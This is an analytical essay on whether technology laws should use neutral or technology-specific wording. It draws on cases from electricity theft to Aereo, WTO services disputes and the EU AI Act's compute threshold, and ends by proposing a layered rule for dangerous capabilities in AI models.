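Ohm's argument depends on a legislature that responds when technology changes. A 1986 American statute let police obtain emails without a warrant once they had been in storage for more than 180 days. The statute was written when few people left messages on a server that long. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to end the 180-day distinction, but the Senate never passed the bill.

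The remaining argument for broad words, that they carry a law's purpose forward, depends on courts being willing to use that purpose. Early in the twentieth century, Dutch judges had to decide whether someone who tampered with an electricity meter had stolen "goods". Leenes, who teaches technology regulation at Tilburg, recounts that the Dutch Supreme Court took the provision's purpose to be protecting people's assets. It held that electricity counted as goods because it has value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it. Germany's highest court had faced nearly the same question in 1899 and decided that electricity was not a "thing" that anyone could steal. The German parliament made stealing electricity a separate offence the following year. The words were about equally open in both countries, but the Dutch court was willing to interpret them in light of the law's purpose.

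Wang and colleagues add that naming a technique gives firms a reason to design around it. They cite European seed producers who switched from gene splicing to mutagenesis, which the rules on genetically modified organisms exempted. The example is a little weak, since breeders had been irradiating seeds for decades before those rules existed. A clearer one is the 1994 American ban on assault weapons. Congress defined many of the banned rifles by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount, and manufacturers went on selling nearly identical rifles without those features.

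Firms also design around neutral wording. American law gives copyright owners control over transmitting a work to the public "by means of any device or process". In 2012 a company called Aereo began sending broadcast television over the internet without paying the broadcasters. It gave each subscriber a separate antenna and a separate copy of each programme, because an appeals court had ruled in 2008 that a recording service built on individual copies was not performing "to the public".

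### The case for specific wording

People should be able to know their legal duties in advance, but Aereo could not. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three, mainly because it resembled the cable companies that Congress meant to cover in 1976. The majority declined to say what this meant for cloud storage. Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) uses copyright law to question whether technology-neutral statutes deliver what their supporters promise.

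Uncertainty about how to comply hurts small firms most. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, point out that any company can understand an order to install a certain component, but a company ordered to achieve a certain result may not know which equipment is good enough. Some regulators solve this by listing examples of technology that meets the standard while letting firms choose something else.

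That solution shows that a rule can provide certainty without being technology-specific. Even under a technology-specific rule such as the AI Act's compute threshold, a provider may be unsure whether to count the compute of a "teacher" model.

New technology can also change what is at stake, which is Ohm's strongest point about extending old powers to it. Under the 1986 statute, American police could record the numbers someone dialled if they certified to a court that the information was relevant to an investigation. They did not need the evidence that a search warrant requires. In 2001 Congress replaced the wording about telephone numbers with the more neutral "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which also describes the addresses on emails and other internet traffic. But a record of someone's internet traffic can reveal far more than a list of telephone calls, so the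 same low standard now protects people less.

Legislators who want equal treatment should ask whether the old balance still makes sense for the new technology. A technology-specific law carries the opposite risk, that people have no protection from a new technology while the legislature decides what to do.

Finally, broad words pass decisions to unelected interpreters. Meyers and colleagues accept this and think it can work well if expert regulators keep their guidance current and companies deal with them openly. They concede that it depends on companies not exploiting knowledge the regulator lacks. Under the AI Act, much of the detail on high-risk systems will come from private standards bodies, in which industry has strong influence. But specific wording leaves fewer decisions with legislators than one might expect. Commission officials, for example, chose what to count towards the 10<sup>25</sup>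 threshold that legislators set.

### When to settle a rule's content

Much of this debate mixes two questions. One is whether a rule names a technology. The other is whether lawmakers settle its content before people act or leave that to a judge afterwards. Lawyers call the first kind of content a rule and the second a standard. The council that wanted quiet evenings could have combined them in any way:

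| | Content settled in advance | Content settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-neutral | No noise above 55 decibels at the garden fence | No unreasonable noise |
| Technology-specific | No petrol machines after eight o'clock | Petrol machines must run reasonably quietly |

Wang and colleagues note that rules are over-inclusive or under-inclusive because drafters settle their content in advance, not because drafters name a technology. In practice, naming a technology and settling content in advance go together because regulators choose technical criteria for ease of use, and these criteria are often numbers.

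*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that the more often people will need to know what the law requires, the stronger the case for a rule over a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to decide its content beforehand, but a standard takes more work every time a company asks a lawyer what it means or a court applies it.

Suppose officials need 1,000 hours to write a rule and 100 to write a standard, and each company then needs one hour to apply the rule or ten to interpret the standard. The rule takes 900 more hours to write but saves each company nine, so it saves time overall once more than 100 companies have used it. If technology makes the rule useless after two years, it saves time overall only if more than 100 companies use it within those two years.

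Kaplow's framework favours specific numbers for common, similar cases and standards for rare or varied ones. It gives compute thresholds less support than their defenders might hope, because only a few dozen models a year cross the EU's threshold and they differ a good deal. But many more developers have to check that they are below it, and a specific number gives them the quick answer they need.

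The calculation also assumes that a standard's content can be settled afterwards. A court can decide after the event whether a chatbot gave negligent tax advice. After an engineered epidemic, a judgment about reasonable care would come too late to be of much use, although the threat of one may encourage care beforehand. Courts can also make a standard more like a rule, because each precedent saves the next company some of the work of determining what the standard requires.

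### Testing the arguments on the record

The table lists the main disputes and rules by drafting style. The last column covers the period from the first lawsuit, complaint or official step to the final answer, unless an entry gives another starting point.

| Rule, and year of the wording | Drafting style | New thing | Covered? | Who decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stolen vehicles Act, 1919 | Neutral: "any other self-propelled vehicle" | Aeroplane | No | US Supreme Court | 5 years after the flight |
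| UK Abortion Act, 1967 | Neutral as to method | Drug-induced abortion run largely by nurses | Yes | House of Lords | Under 1 year |
| UK Patents Act, 1977 | Neutral: "inventor" | AI system named as inventor | No | UK Supreme Court | 5 years |
| UK embryology Act, 1990 | Specific: "fertilisation" | Cloned embryos | Yes | House of Lords | 16 months from first judgment |
| US telephone Act, 1991, on voices | Neutral: "artificial" | Cloned voices | Yes | Federal Communications Commission | Under 3 weeks after the calls |
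| Same Act, on diallers | Specific: number generator | Dialling from stored lists | No | US Supreme Court | 6 years |
| EU tariff on computers, 1994 | Specific: named machines | Network equipment | Left undecided | WTO Appellate Body | 19 months |
| US services schedule, 1994 | Neutral: "recreational services" | Online betting | Yes | WTO Appellate Body | 2 years |
| EU data directive, 1995 | Neutral: "transfer" | Web pages open to the world | No | EU Court of Justice | Over 2 years |
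| Information Technology Agreement, 1996 | Specific: codes and descriptions | Multifunction monitors, boxes and printers | Yes | WTO panel | Over 2 years |
| EU directive on modified organisms, 2001 | Specific: techniques | Gene-edited plants | Yes | EU Court of Justice | Over 3 years |
| China's services schedule, 2001 | Neutral: "distribution" | Music downloads | Yes | WTO Appellate Body | Over 2 years |
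| US export regulations, used in 2026 | Neutral: "export", "release" | Remote use of an AI model | Order withdrawn, no ruling | US Commerce Department | 18 days |
| Draft AI Act, 2021 | Neutral: intended purpose | ChatGPT | Partly: no rules for the model behind it | EU lawmakers | 20 months from launch |
| AI Act threshold, 2024 | Specific: 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Capable models trained with less compute | Only if the Commission designates them | European Commission | Unchanged after 2 years |

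Neutral wording clearly covered the new thing in four rows out of nine, and specific wording in three out of six, so neither style was reliable. Reed's explanation fits two of the three clear failures of neutral wording well, since "inventor" assumed a person and "transfer" assumed a copy that someone hands over. In the third, neutral wording failed to cover the aeroplane because of the need to give fair warning before sending someone to prison.

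Specific wording worked better than its reputation suggests because judges and panels could also rely on evidence of purpose. The House of Lords relied on what Parliament was trying to control. In the technology agreement, the negotiators had written what a modem is for next to the word "modem". Judges had no such help with the diallers, because Congress had specified a component that marketers later stopped using.

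Amending a law is slow only in some cases. The British ban on reproductive cloning and the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act were quicker than nearly every court case in the table, but the stolen vehicles law and the list of duty-free technology went without an update for well over a decade. Unlike a court, which must decide the case before it, a legislature can leave a question unanswered indefinitely.

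Specific wording did not remove the need for interpretation either. Judges or trade tribunals decided five of the six technology-specific entries in the table and six of the nine neutral ones. The concern about certainty is better supported. Several of these decisions took two years or more, and a company that waits that long for a ruling on an AI product will probably have replaced the product by then.

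### Disputes that never reach a tribunal

The counts are not success rates, because the table contains mostly disputes that somebody thought worth fighting. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why such cases are a poor sample. If both sides can see who will win, they settle or never start a case, so the cases that reach judgment are mostly close ones. Under their simplest assumptions, each side then wins about half the time, however clear the law is for everyone else.

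Definitions that cause no trouble don't produce famous judgments, so the successes of neutral wording are easy to miss. For example, a 2002 EU directive defined an electronic communications network by its function, conveying signals, and Meyers and colleagues report that the definition has covered many new technologies since.

The sample also lacks the obvious failures of specific wording. When a levy names magnetic tape and everyone buys memory cards, musicians lobby for a new law, since no lawyer would advise them to sue. Leaving out these failures, along with the clearest successes of neutral drafting, probably makes the two styles look more alike than they are. The sample also omits neutral rules that companies quietly ignore, like the notification duty Reed described.

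Governments also filter WTO disputes by choosing which industries' complaints to take up. The United States brought the music case for an industry with large exports and good lawyers. A small software firm shut out of a foreign market by an old definition may sell elsewhere instead of asking its government to bring a case.

### How trade negotiators protect themselves

Some governments took precautions before any tribunal had ruled. In the services schedules that Anuradha compared, nine of twenty members had marked cross-border hotel services as not feasible, with "Unbound" and an asterisk, while seven had written "None", meaning no limitations. Members have not discussed whether accommodation websites supply hotel services across borders. If a tribunal decides that they do, the nine will be free to restrict those websites, but the seven may not be.

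Japan went further in its agreements with Mexico, Chile and Switzerland. It reserved the right to adopt any measure on new services, except those its government recognised or should have recognised when the agreement took effect. It made a second reservation for services supplied in a way that was "not technically feasible" at that time. To limit disputes, the first reservation specifies that the government should have recognised any service listed explicitly in Japan's industrial classification or the United Nations list of 1991.

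Japan had signed all three agreements before the panel ruled on China's music commitment, so that ruling cannot have prompted the clause. The gambling case may have influenced the later agreements, but the long disagreement over electronic delivery in the WTO's services council seems at least as likely a source.

Japan used similar wording in the Trans-Pacific Partnership to keep the option of restricting services not yet invented. The wording matters more there because, unlike under the WTO's services treaty, a government opens every service except those it lists, so a new service would otherwise be open from the day someone invents it. Negotiators had also learned to address the internet explicitly, and the agreement's digital trade chapter confirms that its rules on services apply to services delivered electronically.

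Canada and the EU chose a test that officials can apply without knowing what anybody foresaw. Their trade agreement, signed in 2016, exempts a new service from several obligations if it cannot be classified in the 1991 United Nations list. But the list has residual classes for "other" services, so a lawyer could fit almost any service into it, and the exemption may be very narrow.

Legal services are in the 1991 list, so neither agreement treats legal advice from an AI system abroad as a new service unless a tribunal decides that advice from a machine is a different service from advice from a lawyer. Japan's second reservation does not obviously cover it either, since lawyers were already advising foreign clients by email when Japan signed. Printing a house by remote control from abroad is a better candidate for that reservation, because nobody could supply building work that way at the time.

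Anuradha fears that broad readings will discourage governments from making future commitments. The trade agreements give only modest support to that fear. Governments kept making wider commitments after the gambling and music rulings, though they also added escape clauses.

### What AI lawmakers can expect

In trade law, a government's commitments may turn out to cover technology it did not foresee, so governments write clauses to exclude new things. In AI regulation, legislators want the definition to cover unforeseen systems, and companies ask for exclusions. If the Court of Justice interprets "AI system" broadly in its first major case, industries with old statistical software will probably ask for a list of exemptions. The EU's narrowing of "safety component" in 2026 shows how such requests can lead to a narrower definition.

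Tying such an exemption to what was known at a certain date would be a poor way to write it. Under a test like "should have been recognised", the parties have to search historical records, as they did in the music case. The test also fixes the baseline at that date. Canada and the EU, for example, tied the meaning of "new" to a list that was already twenty-five years old when they signed their agreement.

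Trade negotiators could also settle how commitments apply to AI now, while it is fairly easy. A government that opens its market for legal or medical services can state whether the commitment includes advice that no qualified person has reviewed. The Uruguay Round negotiators who wrote "None", meaning no limitations, could not do the same for the internet, at least not in the form it later took.

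The comparison is limited because a parliament can change a definition by a vote, while a government that wants to withdraw a trade commitment has to compensate its trading partners. Trade negotiators therefore have more reason to be cautious beforehand. AI lawmakers can use broader wording, provided they actually revisit it.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

Wang and colleagues argue that neutral rules suit AI built for one task better than general-purpose AI. Programs that score job applicants, borrowers or tenants use different methods, but they all help someone decide about a person. They raise much the same concerns about fairness and explanation, so a legislature can write one neutral duty for all of them.

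Such programs are also easier to check. The developer trains the program on some past cases with known outcomes and tests it on the rest. An outsider who uses the same data and measure should get the same result. The developer and the customer usually both know what the program is for, so a court can ask what harm they should have foreseen.

A general-purpose model has no single task to test it on, and its developer may never learn of most of its uses. Benchmarks measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often only weakly related to performance in a real job. Responsibility is also harder to divide. American product liability law normally holds the maker of a component liable only if the component is defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. This rule works for a brake pad, which stays the same when it is installed in a car. But when a customer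 retrains a model, the component itself changes, and a court may struggle to separate the developer's work from the customer's.

So a neutral rule aimed at the model has little to attach to beyond the technical features that Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for harm. One might expect them to conclude that general-purpose AI needs technology-specific law. They conclude instead that lawmakers should aim neutral rules at the uses, and use technical criteria only as a last resort, where three conditions hold:

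- neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits outweigh the harm that specific rules may do.

Nuclear safety is their model case, since nobody would rely on general liability law to prevent a meltdown. They also suggest that a duty on makers of image generators to filter out fake intimate pictures of real people might qualify, because the harm is immediate and easy to inflict on a large scale.

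The advice to regulate uses is sound for most commercial uses. A bank that uses a chatbot to assess loans, for example, can be held responsible for its lending decisions. The advice fails where no company stands between the model and the harm. Someone who asks a public model for help with a pathogen is the only "deployer", and a rule about uses can be enforced against that person only after the request, if at all. Only the developer can refuse the request, watch for a pattern of such requests or protect the model's weights from theft. A duty on the developer is therefore necessary, but it doesn't follow that compute is the right way to choose which developers bear it.

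Wang and colleagues also suggest looking beyond AI in the pathogen case. An attacker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as information. A duty on suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders works the same whether the customer's design came from a textbook or a chatbot, so it is about as neutral as a rule can be. Wang and colleagues warn that AI could weaken such barriers, for instance by finding a route that uses materials nobody controls. Regulators would have to keep checking that the screening still covers what an attacker would buy.

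### Combining the two styles

Koops recommends laws on several levels, with open wording at the top and concrete rules beneath it that lawmakers evaluate periodically. For a dangerous ability in AI models, a combined law might read like this:

1. A developer must take reasonable care that its models do not give people serious help in causing mass casualties.
2. A developer whose model took more than a stated amount of compute to train, or whom the regulator designates, must test for such abilities and report the results.
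3. The regulator must review the stated amount every year and may change it.
4. The stated amount lapses after three years unless the regulator renews or replaces it.

The neutral duty applies to every developer, including one whose model gains a dangerous ability with little compute, so a company can't escape all responsibility by training a model just under the compute threshold. The threshold only determines which companies have paperwork to do, so an error in setting it does less harm than it would if the whole law depended on it. A small developer would still face some uncertainty about what "reasonable care" means, which the regulator could reduce by giving examples of adequate precautions, a method Maxwell and Bourreau describe.

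The AI Act comes close to the first three parts, but its number has no expiry date.

Legislators have to decide what happens if the expiry date passes and nobody has acted. The American ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit, so its opponents only had to wait, and it lapsed in full in September 2004. If an expired compute threshold meant that no developer had to test anything, companies would have the same reason to stall.

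A better default is to let the number lapse but keep the testing duty, so that every developer whose model might have the dangerous ability would have to test for it. Large companies would then want a new number as much as the regulator does, because a number is easier to plan around. This would be hard on small developers if the regulator missed its deadline, which is a reason to make it announce the new number a year ahead, before companies reserve chips.
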